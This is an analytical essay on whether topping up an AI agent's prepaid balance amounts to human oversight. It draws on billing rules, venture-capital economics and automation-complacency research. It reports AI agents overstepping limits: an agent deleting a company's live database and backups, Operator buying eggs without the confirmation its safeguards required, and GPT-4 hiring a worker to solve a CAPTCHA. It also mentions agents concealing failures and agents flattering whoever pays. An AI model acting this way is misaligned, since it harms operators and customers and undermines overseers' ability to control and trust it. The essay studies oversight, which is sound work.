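# Funding Top-Ups as Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents

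## How a deployed agent is paid for and when a person must act

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, using tools and paid services. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it. An agent costs money for as long as it runs, and most agents draw on an account that a person has to top up. If nobody adds credit, or nobody replaces an expired access key, the agent stops.

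A top-up is a human decision to add money or credit so that an agent can keep running. Operators make top-ups for billing reasons, but each one is also a checkpoint, a point at which the agent cannot continue until a person, or a rule a person set, lets it. Someone who is about to pay has an occasion to review what the agent has been doing, and can decline. A checkpoint that exists for another purpose, such as billing, and provides supervision only as a side effect is an implicit checkpoint. People disagree about how much supervision a top-up provides. The question matters because software can now make the payment instead of a person, and because an agent that earned its own running costs might never run out of money. No published study appears to have measured top-ups as a form of oversight, so the evidence comes by analogy from permission prompts, spending incidents, research on how people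 monitor automation, and the economics of funding.

### An agent at $30 a day

Suppose an agent tracks suppliers' prices for a small retailer around the clock and occasionally buys a data set or places a small order. It costs $30 a day to run and draws on a prepaid balance of $210. After seven days the balance is empty and the agent stops, unless someone adds money.

Most of the $30 goes on calls to a language model, which providers charge for by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. The hosted machine that runs an agent session costs $0.08 an hour, and web searches cost $10 per thousand. At those prices, $30 covers a full day of machine time ($1.92), 400 searches ($4), 3.52 million tokens of input ($14.08) and half a million tokens of output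 ($10). An agent uses more input than output because it typically resends its session history to the model with each request, though providers discount text they have recently processed.

The figure is plausible. Anthropic reports that Claude Code, a coding agent, costs an average of about $13 per developer per active day across the companies that use it, and less than $30 for 90% of users. The comparison with an unattended agent is loose because developers are usually present while Claude Code runs. But even Claude Code can continue to incur costs when no one is paying attention. A scheduled task runs at its set interval while the session is idle, and each extra agent in a team keeps using tokens until it exits.

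### Prepaid and postpaid billing

Under prepaid billing, the operator buys credit first and the provider deducts usage from it. Under postpaid billing, the provider charges for accumulated costs at the end of the month or when they reach a set amount.

Prepayment is now the usual way to buy model access directly. OpenAI applies it to all new accounts that use its models through an API, the interface that other software calls, according to *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. Most of Anthropic's customers also prepay, though some with a sales agreement receive a monthly invoice, according to *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. New customers for Google's Gemini models prepay by default, and Google's *Billing* describes a programme to move existing developer accounts to prepayment too. Cloud marketplaces can instead bill in arrears. An operator who buys Claude through Amazon's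 cloud platform, for example, pays after use and holds no prepaid credit.

Many operators will pay for some services in advance and others afterwards. Google Cloud lets a single billing account hold a prepaid balance for Gemini and pay afterwards for everything else. If the retailer's agent were billed this way, an empty balance would cut off its model calls, but its rented servers would keep running and adding to the next bill. Any script the agent had left running on those servers would continue too.

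A purely postpaid account has no balance to run out, so the person acts only after the money is spent. Any automatic stop then has to come from a hard cap, which refuses further spending, rather than an advisory limit, which only sends a warning. Google sets monthly hard caps on both prepaid and postpaid accounts, starting at $250 for the lowest paid tier. At $30 a day, the example agent would reach that cap on its ninth day. But Google automatically moves an account up a tier once it has paid $100 and three days have passed since its first payment. The retailer's opening purchase of $210 would meet the first condition immediately. Within the first week, the cap would rise to $2,000 a month, more than twice what the agent spends, without anyone choosing to raise it.

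### Adding credit, renewing a credential, approving a payment

The person with billing rights adds credit, and may not be the person who understands what the agent does. At Anthropic, the buyer needs an Admin or Billing role. The purchase page shows the balance and the credit used, but the buyer can add credit without opening the agent's logs. In the example, the buyer returns every seven days, but that interval depends on how much they buy. OpenAI's minimum purchase of $5 would run the agent for four hours, while Google's maximum of $5,000 would run it for more than five months. Credit at all three companies generally expires after a year, so someone must eventually buy more even after a very large purchase.

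If nobody buys more credit, requests start to fail. At Google, they fail for every key in every project on the billing account at once, so an operator with ten agents on one account can't refill for only some of them.

A credential is a key, token or certificate that gives an agent access to a service. It often has an expiry date, and it can expire while there is still money in the account. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists the choices for a new key: 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period, or no expiry. The person who created the key gets an email a week before it expires if it lasts at least 14 days, or a day before if it lasts at least 7 days but under 14. Shorter-lived keys expire without a warning email. That person has to know which agent uses the key and that it needs a new one, but not how the agent has behaved. After expiry the agent's requests fail and nobody can reactivate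 the old key, so someone has to create another and install it wherever the agent reads it. With a 30-day key, the retailer would do this about once for every four top-ups.

Other services require renewal less often. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* gives a default maximum lifetime of 366 days for the code-hosting service's fine-grained access tokens, and the older "classic" tokens need not expire. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* says customers of the French model developer can create a key with no expiry date unless a policy forbids it.

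At the other extreme, some credentials last only minutes. Shorter lifetimes are safer because they limit how long a stolen credential stays useful, but no one could renew a key by hand every hour. In Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, tokens last between 60 seconds and 24 hours, with a default of one hour. The agent's software obtains a new token before the old one expires, so the most frequent renewals involve no person.

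A person may have to approve a payment when the agent buys from an outside seller, usually with money separate from the $30 of running costs. Fireblocks, which supplies digital-asset wallets to companies, documents a setup in which the agent has a funded wallet but never holds its keys, and must request a signature for each payment. The operator's rules cap the size of a payment and the total per hour or day, and restrict who can receive money. They can also route payments above a threshold to a human approver, who decides on each one individually in a phone app. If the threshold is $50 and the agent only makes $1 payments, none of them will go to the approver.

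If the approver ignores the request, the payment does not go through, but the agent can continue work that does not depend on it. When the whole session has to wait, the delay can cost little. Anthropic's hosted service, for example, does not charge for machine time while a session waits for a person to confirm an action. The trade outlet PYMNTS would rely more on approvals and rules than on balances. Its *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that treasuries should keep the money in one place and give agents only permission to spend it.

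### What the balance limits

Write *B* for the balance and *c* for the daily cost. If nobody acts:

- days until the stop = *B* / *c*
- possible further spending = *B*

For the example, that is 210 / 30 = 7 days and $210. Spending can slightly exceed the balance because metering lags behind use, and OpenAI tells customers not to treat the balance as an instant cutoff. If the agent also has a purchasing wallet, it can spend that balance too. For this reason, Fireblocks advises operators to keep the wallet's balance small and refill it on a schedule.

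Suppose a fault traps the agent in a loop and its cost rises to $300 a day. Its $210 balance would run out in about 17 hours, but the possible loss would still be $210. A prepaid balance is therefore a decent defence against runaway bills.

It is a much odder timetable for human attention. Suppose the retailer switches to Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs one-fortieth as much per token as Opus 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With the same token counts, searches and machine time, the daily cost drops to about $6.50 and the $210 lasts a month. A weaker model now runs the agent, which still has the same access to the retailer's systems, yet a person has to act only a quarter as often.

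A balance also covers whatever draws on the account, over any number of tasks, while a budget can limit a single job. Docker's *Budget*, documentation for the software company's agent tool, describes optional limits on the money, tokens or working time of one run. None are set by default. A run that crosses a limit ends with no offer to continue, and someone has to edit the configuration to allow more.

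### Auto-recharge

Auto-recharge refills a balance from a stored card without a new human decision. The operator sets the balance that triggers a refill, either the amount to add or the level to restore, and in some systems a monthly limit. OpenAI turns it on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing. Google recommends it to avoid interruptions, and Anthropic lets administrators turn it on from the billing page.

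Google's example of the setting adds $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. For the retailer's agent, it would trigger the first charge after six days and another every three days and eight hours after that, all from one decision the retailer made on the first day. With no monthly limit, the formula no longer gives a stopping date, and spending can exceed $210.

A monthly limit *M* restores both, at least for the current month. The agent runs for (*B* + *M*) / *c* days and can spend *B* + *M*. The table assumes the retailer starts on the first of a 30-day month and uses Google's example rule.

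| Arrangement | Days until the agent stops if nobody acts | Possible further spending |
|---|---|---|
| $210 balance, manual top-ups | 7 | $210 |
| Auto-recharge, $300 monthly limit | 17 | $510 in the first month, then up to $300 a month |
| Auto-recharge, no monthly limit | No stop while the card works | Whatever the card and the provider's caps allow |

The limit in the middle row blocks recharges only until the next month begins. An agent that stopped on day 17 could therefore start again two weeks later without anyone deciding that it should. Manual purchases do not count towards the limit, so a person can still add any amount.

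A person is most likely to have to step in when a payment fails. OpenAI emails the customer when an automatic recharge does not go through, and if nobody fixes the card, the balance runs down. Someone who used to top up the balance every week then has to act only every few years, when the bank card expires.

### Money spent and harm done

These figures don't measure the harm an agent can do. A hundred tokens of output, which cost a fifth of a cent at Opus 5.5 prices, are enough for a command that deletes the retailer's customer records. The agent could issue that command in the first minute of the first day, with almost all of the $210 still in the account. The customers and the retailer would bear the loss, and it would not appear on the provider's bill.

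The balance limits how long harm can build up when, for example, the agent repeats a bad order every morning. An agent that stops after seven days can place only seven such orders. The balance offers no protection against harm that is quick or irreversible.

### Five functions of a checkpoint

A checkpoint can contribute to oversight in five ways. This working list is not based on any standard, and it applies equally to top-ups and to checkpoints designed for oversight.

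1. It stops the agent by default. If nobody does anything, work ceases. A manual top-up has this property. A monthly invoice lacks it, at least until the provider cuts off a customer who has not paid.
2. It prompts a periodic look. Someone has to turn up at intervals, and the intervals have to suit the speed at which the agent could get into trouble.
3. It shows relevant information. The person deciding can see what the agent did and what it is about to do. A balance and a usage figure would give away a sudden tripling of costs. They would give no hint of the deleted records.
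4. It involves someone able and willing to refuse. Ability takes authority and enough understanding to judge the work. Willingness depends on what a refusal costs: a shop manager who relies on the agent for tomorrow's orders has a strong reason to pay, and if ten agents share the balance, refusing one means stopping all ten.
5. It limits loss in the meantime. Something has to bound the damage between one look and the next. The balance does that for running costs. Other kinds of damage need other bounds, such as narrower access to the retailer's systems.

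A checkpoint can perform some of these functions without the others. An access token that expires every hour and renews automatically limits what a thief can do with it, but it never requires anyone's attention. Auto-recharge with a monthly limit still caps the loss, but it ends the weekly check, because nobody has a reason to open the billing page, which still shows the same figures. The agent then stops only when it reaches the limit or the card is declined.

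## The view that funding decisions already supervise agents

On this view, the person who pays for top-ups already supervises the agent that depends on them. Few authors state this outright, so the case for it has to draw on a simple argument about defaults and on two related literatures, one about controlling AI agents through the financial system and one about how investors control companies. Neither literature discusses top-ups, so applying them to the retailer's price-tracking agent means reasoning by analogy.

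### Stopping by default

On this view, a prepaid agent needs repeated consent because it stops if the operator does nothing. The retailer's agent, with its $210 balance, is still running in its tenth week only because someone has chosen nine times to keep it going.

If the retailer instead paid for the agent by monthly invoice and could switch it off with a button, the agent would keep running until someone noticed a problem, decided that it mattered and pressed the button. A prepaid agent stops when everyone is too busy to top it up, and the retailer loses a few days of price data. For anyone worried about faulty agents, that is better than leaving a faulty one running.

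The stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation either, because the provider rejects requests on its own servers, whatever the agent's instructions or goals are.

How much this default is worth depends on how often nobody acts. Suppose the agent develops a fault that anyone reading its logs would spot, and that whoever spots it stops the agent. Let *r* be the chance that someone reads the logs in a given week, and *n* the chance that nobody either reads them or pays. Then:

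- average weeks until the agent stops, with a button = 1 / *r*
- average weeks until the agent stops, with a weekly top-up = 1 / (*r* + *n*)

If someone reads the logs one week in five, and nobody does anything one week in ten, the average falls from 5 weeks to about 3.3. Those rates are invented, but under the formula the default helps only in the weeks of neglect. A retailer that relies on the agent every day will never forget to pay, so *n* is zero and the top-up does no better than the button unless it prompts people to read the logs. If the weekly visit to the billing page raised *r* from 0.2 to 0.5, the average would fall from 5 weeks to 2.

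Stopping by default is therefore most useful for agents that nobody wants any more. A developer sets up an agent for a project, the project ends, and the developer changes jobs. Nobody will read the agent's logs, but nobody will top up its balance either, so it stops when the money runs out. If it were billed monthly, it would keep running until someone in the accounts department questioned the charge. This is probably the best argument for the view, and it doesn't assume that people are attentive.

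### Financial access as a control lever

The closest published argument concerns payments in general. Peter Denton proposes in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (September 2025) that authorities could control agents by controlling their access to money. Denton works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division and published the piece on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog, but his views are not necessarily the Bank's.

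Denton begins with the difficulty of switching an agent off. An agent can run across several cloud services and countries, so there is often no single place to shut it down. Governments that want to control the training of powerful models have looked to the advanced chips that training requires. Chips suit the purpose because authorities can detect them, count them and deny access to them, and because few companies supply them. But chip controls do less about models that are already trained, which can become much more capable when connected to new tools.

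Money is one of those tools, because an agent can use it to hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertising. Denton gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which in 2023 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out.

He then argues that financial activity has the same four useful properties as chips. It is quantifiable, so a rule can set a limit in dollars. It is concentrated, because most payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and processors. It is detectable, because those firms can observe the transactions, and excludable, because they can block them. Denton draws on the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who describe how firms at the centre of a global network gain the power to watch what flows through it and cut others off. Banks already use both powers to enforce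 sanctions and rules against money laundering. This enforcement misses a lot, but Denton thinks it only has to create enough friction to discourage the conduct.

Denton concludes that if agents come to rely on networks such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, withdrawing their access could act as a de facto "kill switch". The authorities could restore access later if the danger proved smaller than feared. He also suggests rules for agents' wallets, and expects that even agents using cryptocurrency would mostly still need the regulated financial system. He limits the claim to the present economy, in which he says an AI system without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale.

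This supports the part of the view that treats money as a means of control. It gives less support to the part about repeated consent, because with Denton's switch the agent keeps its access until a bank or regulator decides to withdraw it. The switch works like the stop button, except that a larger institution controls it. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, another post on the Bank's staff blog, Prem Munday also gives the work to institutions. Developers are to build legally sound systems, and regulators and infrastructure operators are to work out how existing rules apply. Neither account gives a particular role to the shop manager with a company card.

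In another respect, withholding a top-up gives more control over an agent than freezing its payments. Denton mainly discusses money that an agent pays to others. If a bank froze the purchasing wallet of the retailer's agent, the agent could no longer buy data sets, but it could still read and change the retailer's records. If its model credit ran out, it could do none of these things, although scripts it had already started might continue. Nearly every agent that uses a commercial model depends on such credit, including agents that never buy anything.

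Denton also reports that a *Washington Post* journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without first asking for confirmation as its safeguards required. A card network could see the amount and the seller, but not whether the customer had agreed to the purchase. The journalist knew this at once, which suggests that the person closest to the task may be a better judge of a payment than the institution best placed to block it.

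### Money released in stages

Economists have studied a much older version of the same control. A venture capitalist rarely gives a young company all the money it will need at once, and instead funds the first several months. As the money runs down, the company has to ask for more, and the investor reviews its progress before deciding whether to continue and on what terms. If the prospects are poor, the investor can stop funding the company and lose only the money already paid. The founders know this from the start, so they have a reason to perform well between rounds.

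*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested whether investors use staging in this way. The theory concerns agency costs, the losses when the people running a business pursue their own interests at the expense of those who fund it. Gompers expected these costs to be higher when a company has few tangible assets, when much of its value lies in future growth, and when its assets are of little use to anyone else. Investors can recover some money by selling a failed company's building, but a half-finished drug or unproven software may be worth nothing, so they lose more if they check too late.

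Data from a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies supported the predictions. Investors concentrated on early-stage and high-technology companies, where outsiders know least about what is going on. They monitored more often in industries with a smaller share of tangible assets, more spending on research, and a higher market value relative to the book value of assets, which usually means that investors are paying for expected growth. Gompers inferred the frequency of monitoring from the spacing of funding rounds, so the study shows that investors released money for shorter periods when a company was harder to judge. The data don't cover what investors examined at each round.

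Distance has a similar effect. Tian (2011), in *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing*, found that investors farther from the companies they backed used more rounds, left less time between them and put less money into each. Distant investors probably rely more on being able to withhold the next payment because it is harder for them to visit.

An operator with an unattended agent is in much the same position as the distant investor. If watching the agent all day is impractical, giving it small amounts of money at short intervals is a reasonable substitute that needs no special technology.

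### Spare cash and outside funders

Staged funding works only while the company needs the investor's money. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) explains what can go wrong when the company doesn't need it.

Managers run a company on behalf of its shareholders, but they may want it to grow too big because a larger company gives them more power and their pay tends to rise with sales. If the company has to raise money to expand, outside investors can examine the plan and then refuse to fund it or demand a high price. A company with plenty of cash can expand without that examination. Jensen calls this cash "free cash flow", meaning what remains after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. By definition, managers who reinvest it in the company are funding projects that aren't expected to earn more than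 that cost.

Jensen's most detailed evidence comes from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, and by the early 1980s the industry had excess capacity but was still very profitable. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies generated $48.5 billion in cash. Their managers kept spending heavily on exploration and development even though the average return was below the cost of capital. Jensen cites estimates that the industry found reserves worth between less than 60 cents and 90 cents for every dollar it spent. Oil companies also bought businesses outside their field, including a retailer acquired by Mobil and an office-equipment maker acquired by Exxon. Jensen counts such purchases among the least successful of the decade.

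Share prices seem to support Jensen's theory. Between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more spending on exploration and to rise when it announced less. Other industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment. This is a narrow test because it rests on one industry in an unusual decade, and Jensen acknowledged that many of the theory's predictions remained untested.

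Jensen points out that a fast-growing company with good projects but no spare cash has to keep returning to the financial markets, and each time investors can assess the business, its managers and their plans. A prepaid agent is in this position whenever its balance runs low. A self-financing agent, which can cover its running costs from its earnings and spend them without human approval, would be like the cash-rich oil companies.

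Two years earlier, the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook had used the same mechanism to explain dividends in *Two Agency-Cost Explanations of Dividends* (1984). Companies often pay cash out to shareholders while raising new money from investors, even though keeping the cash would be cheaper. Easterbrook argues that small shareholders each own too little of the company to make watching its managers worthwhile. A dividend leaves the managers with less cash, so to pay for the next project they must go to banks or to buyers of new shares and bonds, who inspect the company before providing money. The small shareholders benefit from this inspection.

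Some later evidence fits this view. Gordon and Dietz (2006), in *Dividends and Taxes*, compared three models of why companies pay dividends and found that the explanation based on control of managers matched the evidence best. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, calculated that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash instead of $160 billion. Managers would have controlled an extra $1.6 trillion with no additional monitoring and no better projects to spend it on. The calculation shows how large the temptation to misspend would have been, but not how many managers would have given in to it.

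Managers decide how much to pay in dividends, which weakens dividends as a check on them. Goshen makes this objection in *Shareholder Dividend Options* and adds that courts do not compel managers to pay more. Jensen preferred debt for a similar reason. Managers can cut a dividend, but if the company misses a debt payment, its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court. For an agent that earns money, the equivalent of a binding payout would be a sweep, a rule that moves its earnings to an account a person controls.

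### From a funding round to a $210 top-up

An investor gets far more information and control from a funding round than the retailer gets from a top-up. Kaplan and Strömberg (2004), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, studied 67 investments using the written analyses of the 11 venture capital firms that made them. In these analyses, the firms described each company's strengths and risks and what they expected to do after investing. Investors with more control intervened more in management. Investors can demand accounts, negotiate new terms and, with enough control, replace the chief executive. The person topping up $210 may see only a balance and a usage figure, and the billing page lets them only pay or not pay.

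Investors' attention also has an effect separate from their money. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend studied what happened when new airline routes shortened investors' journeys to companies they had already backed. The investors became more involved on site, and the companies produced more innovation and were more likely to reach a successful exit, such as a stock-market listing. New airline routes have little to do with the quality of a particular start-up, so the improvement can't simply reflect investors spending more time with their best companies. It came from investors visiting and getting involved, which a card payment doesn't require.

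Running out of money may also matter less to an agent than to a founder. A founder who knows the money will run out in nine months has a reason to meet the targets throughout that time. The retailer's agent may have no information about its balance and no instruction that makes the balance matter. Topping up can still weed out a bad agent, but it probably won't make an agent behave better between payments, which is much of the value of staged funding. An agent that did respond to the threat of losing funding might respond badly, for instance by writing reports that please whoever pays, as founders sometimes do.

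Gompers found shorter intervals between funding rounds where a company was harder to judge. The interval between top-ups doesn't depend on how hard the agent is to judge, and switching to a cheaper, weaker model lengthens it. The retailer could easily correct this by buying $30 of credit at a time while the agent is new, which would bring someone back every day, and moving to $210 after a month without trouble.

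The cost of review is a harder problem to solve. An investor putting in $5 million can afford weeks of checking. If an hour of the shop manager's time costs $40, an hour's review before each weekly $210 top-up adds 19% to the cost of running the agent. Someone who thinks of the top-up as a $210 purchase will reasonably conclude that it isn't worth an hour of review.

That would be a mistake, because the retailer can lose more than the $210. A venture capitalist's loss is usually limited to the investment, and Jensen's oil managers were wasting money that belonged to shareholders. These studies are about waste, which top-ups are well suited to controlling. An agent that deletes the customer records does damage many times larger than its balance, some of it to people who never funded the agent. The economics of funding is therefore good evidence that top-ups can control an agent's spending,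 but much weaker evidence that they can control its conduct.

The analogy carries over to conduct only if several conditions hold. The agent must have no other source of money, such as auto-recharge or earnings it can spend itself. The person paying must be able to see and understand what the agent did with the last $210. That person must also be able to refuse to fund this agent, or change it, without stopping nine others, and must be willing to manage without it for a while. The money must also run out before a likely fault can do serious damage.

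The retailer could arrange most of this by giving the agent a separate account, keeping top-ups small, and requiring whoever adds money to first read the week's orders and changes to the records. It could not guarantee that the money would run out in time to stop the agent from deleting the records, because even the smallest top-up lasts for hours and the deletion would take a few seconds.

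## The view that paying for an agent is not supervising it

People who hold the opposing view start from that deletion. They argue that if an agent can cause its worst damage in a few seconds for a fraction of a cent, the person who pays for it has approved only an expense. They work on payments, automation and AI agents and hardly mention top-ups, so their arguments, too, apply to the retailer only by analogy.

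### Small bills and large bills

According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. It did so with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The retailer has to fear roughly the same kind of damage. At its rate of $30 a day, nine seconds of running time costs about a third of a cent.

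PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway let one command wipe the data and the backups without confirmation, and that the access tokens had permissions broad enough for the agent to reach live data while working on a test system. None of these weaknesses would have appeared on a bill, and a token's permissions don't depend on the account balance. Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), so the lasting damage was probably smaller than it first looked.

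In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an expensive run in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, and without active human intervention, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The model calls cost $20,000, enough to run the retailer's agent for 22 months, but the worst likely result was a bad compiler and wasted money.

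Anyone who ranked these two runs by cost would have investigated the wrong one. A high bill can reveal a runaway loop, but an agent uses about as many tokens to place a wrong order as to place a correct one.

### The person with the card

In a small shop, the person who pays for the agent may also use it. In a larger company, the payer may be a finance department that sees one invoice line for all the company's agents and never sees an order or a changed record. A finance clerk can refuse to pay more easily than the shop manager can, but has no way of knowing when to refuse.

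Sending the agent's decisions to finance for approval wouldn't necessarily improve oversight. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage imagines a chief financial officer who clears seventeen recommendations from agents after midnight and changes only one, deferring to the agents about 94% of the time. That figure could come from an expert who rightly trusts a good agent or from an exhausted person who wants an empty queue.

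The scenario is invented, but the difficulty is worse for top-ups because they leave less of a record. After a year, the retailer would have a record of 52 payments and no refusals. The record would be the same if someone had read the agent's orders every week and found nothing wrong.

### Permission to spend

Even a payer who sees each purchase may learn little about whether it was a good one. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The holiday is a failure even though the family authorised the spending and the sellers delivered what the agent ordered.

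Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Payment companies are starting to use spending mandates, which record what an agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. A cryptographic signature on a mandate can prove what the family permitted, but not that the agent understood their preferences or acted in their interest. There is also no settled rule for who bears the loss when an agent stays within its budget but chooses badly.

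The gap is wider for a top-up, because the retailer's $210 comes with no instructions, whereas the family at least said what its money was for. But Wagman only partly agrees with those who want closer human supervision. OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet asks a person to approve every purchase, and Wagman thinks this safeguard won't last and shouldn't. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval every time "a faster checkout button", and proposes instead a mandate that records the buyer's priorities and specifies when the agent has to check with the buyer.

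### What watching does to people

The retailer could try to close these gaps by having the payer look at the agent's work, but research on automation gives reasons to doubt how effective that would be.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined factories and power plants where machines had taken over most of the control and people stood by in case something went wrong. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with whatever the designers couldn't automate. That usually includes taking over in an emergency, which is the hardest part of the job, and workers no longer prepare for it through daily practice at controlling the process.

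Bainbridge describes several ways this goes wrong. Skills fade without use. Workers also lose their sense of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to it for more than about half an hour. Some plants tried to hold workers' attention by having them log the readings, but Bainbridge notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

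The half-hour limit applies to continuous watching, so it is a weak objection to a weekly top-up. The other points are stronger. Someone who opens the billing page on a Monday morning has no sense of what the agent has been doing, and would need something like the shift worker's half-hour to find out. A balance is also the sort of number that people can read without taking it in.

The paper's evidence is fairly thin. It is five pages long and draws on a few studies, including comparisons of experienced and inexperienced plant workers and laboratory tests of attention from around 1950. Some of the evidence is observational, such as the example of a plant where workers switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were there. Later researchers tested parts of the argument more directly.

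Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, studied situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what matters in a system's current state. People who only monitor an automated system tend to lose this awareness and then cope badly when the system fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then made it fail. Participants with lower awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept. The most likely cause of the loss was the shift from working on the task to passively receiving information about it.

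In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what it is doing and less able to take over. Slides from a NASA training site summarize later findings that more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, but they also argue that showing people more of what the system is doing can reduce those problems. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley applied the same warning to AI, saying that people monitoring it find it hard to concentrate, especially when it is working well. The retailer is therefore least likely to read an agent's logs carefully when the agent has gone ten weeks without trouble.

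*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related failures. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias is giving a computer's advice more weight than it deserves. This bias leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. Both failures affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent bias.

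Complacency fits the retailer's case better than automation bias does, because the person topping up the balance nearly always has something else to do. Automation bias requires advice to follow, and a billing page gives none. It could arise if the agent wrote a weekly summary of its work and the payer relied on that instead of checking the orders. A company policy of "review before you pay" may also achieve less than intended, if instructions work no better here than they did in the experiments. However, none of those experiments involved paying for anything, and people might be more careful with their own money.

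### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They don't discuss top-ups. They focus mainly on people who have to supervise an agent while using it.

The argument begins with the reviewer's workload, since an agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can examine them and keeps asking for permission to continue. Reviewers fall back on quick judgements and gradually lose track of what the agent is doing. Because the agent does the work, they also lose the skills they would need to spot its mistakes. Its developers may then train it on those careless approvals. If reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed plans more often than plans that invite questions, training can push the agent towards confident,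 easily skimmed plans, which makes later reviews harder.

The evidence for these steps comes from quite different places.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from agents | Evidence from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| People approve quickly instead of thinking each request through | Interviews with developers, a workshop study of software engineers, and users' own accounts | Research on quick and deliberate thinking, including a study of medical students |
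| Monitoring reduces awareness of what the system is doing | Developers' accounts of feeling distant from the code they review | The 1995 navigation experiment and a study of people supervising several drones |
| Skills fade when AI does the work | Little direct evidence | An observational study of doctors using AI in colonoscopies, and research on essay writers and students |
| Training on poor approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Tests in which agents concealed their failures, which bear on only part of this step | Studies of chatbots that flatter users, and of conversations that users rated highly although they left them worse informed |

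The main agent study in the first two rows, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and Mitchell and colleagues add that developers took an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found a good deal of active supervision, with developers setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. Interviews at one point in time can show that people take shortcuts, but not that their judgement has declined.

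That decline is the central claim, and most of the evidence for it is in the third row. In the colonoscopy and essay studies, people got help from AI with a task rather than supervising an agent that did the whole job. The colonoscopy study is also observational, so something other than AI may explain part of its result. The claim does fit four decades of research on other machines, so it is a well-supported prediction for agents, but the decline hasn't been measured in people who supervise them.

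Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often partway through a plan. This is a good reason to think agents are harder to oversee, but a weaker reason to think people can't get better at overseeing them.

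Some of these steps apply to top-ups more than others. A person who has to approve many mostly harmless requests gives them less and less attention, which is known as approval fatigue. One payment a week is unlikely to cause this. Loss of skill is the more serious worry, because it comes from no longer doing the work, however often anyone pays. A manager who used to compare suppliers' prices by hand would probably recognise a suspicious quote, but might not after two years of leaving the comparison to the agent. A successor who had never done the job would not have developed that skill at all.

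*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) draws a much more radical conclusion from people's weaknesses as overseers and argues against human oversight as a general prescription. When AI systems advise people on decisions, users mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice when it would help them most. Himmelreich thinks decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI. If the finding also holds for agents, a manager who did study the logs might sometimes cut off an agent that was right. But an advice system leaves the action to a person, so deferring to it is less risky than deferring to an agent that can delete customer records.

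### False assurance

Critics argue that top-ups achieve little, and that they could also do harm because an organisation that counts them as oversight may not set up any real supervision.

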